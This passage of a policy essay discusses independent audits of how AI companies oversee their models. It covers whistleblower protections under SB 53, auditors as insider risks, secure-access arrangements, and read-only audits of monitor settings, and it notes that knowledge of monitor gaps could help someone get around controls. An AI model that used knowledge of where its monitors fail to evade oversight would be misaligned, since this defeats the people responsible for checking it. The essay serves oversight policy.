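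California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A private auditor such as METR is not on that list. This gap is odd because the auditor may be the only outsider who understands the system well enough to check the claim. Honest companies also need such claims checked, as the case of Ubiquiti's false whistleblower shows. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and, at AAL-4, bounties for disclosing theft or unaccounted-for computing power. They do not propose a bounty for disclosing a disabled monitor, though it would fit the same scheme.

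### Auditors are insiders too

The strongest reason for companies to resist such audits is that an auditor with deep access is an insider under CISA's definition. Auditors can leak or sell secrets, and foreign intelligence services can recruit auditors as well as employees. An auditor who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Privacy and export laws may forbid a company from showing some material to some people. The higher levels make the problem worse because AAL-4 calls for several independent teams, each with full access to the organisation.

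Auditors of oversight would learn what the monitors fail to catch, which is especially sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues warn that knowing how particular controls work can help an adversary get around them. A company might therefore reasonably want only a few people to have this information.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, see only part of the system each, and be legally liable for leaks. In one early example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models and capped how much it could examine. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tested a method in which secure hardware protects both sides' material, though only on small systems that were not in public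 use.

These protections can make it harder to catch executives who tamper. If auditors work in a room and on computers that the company controls, its leaders may be able to see which logs the auditors open and what they are about to ask. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The company will want to watch the auditors in case they steal something, so a third party may need to keep the record of what the auditors did and open it only if someone suspects a leak.

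An audit limited to oversight avoids much of the conflict. To find out whether someone has narrowed a monitor's scope, an auditor needs its settings, change history and approvals, but not model weights, training methods or users' conversations. The auditor also needs only read access, so a dishonest one could not switch the monitor off. A company that refuses such an audit can't convincingly say that it is doing so to protect its weights.
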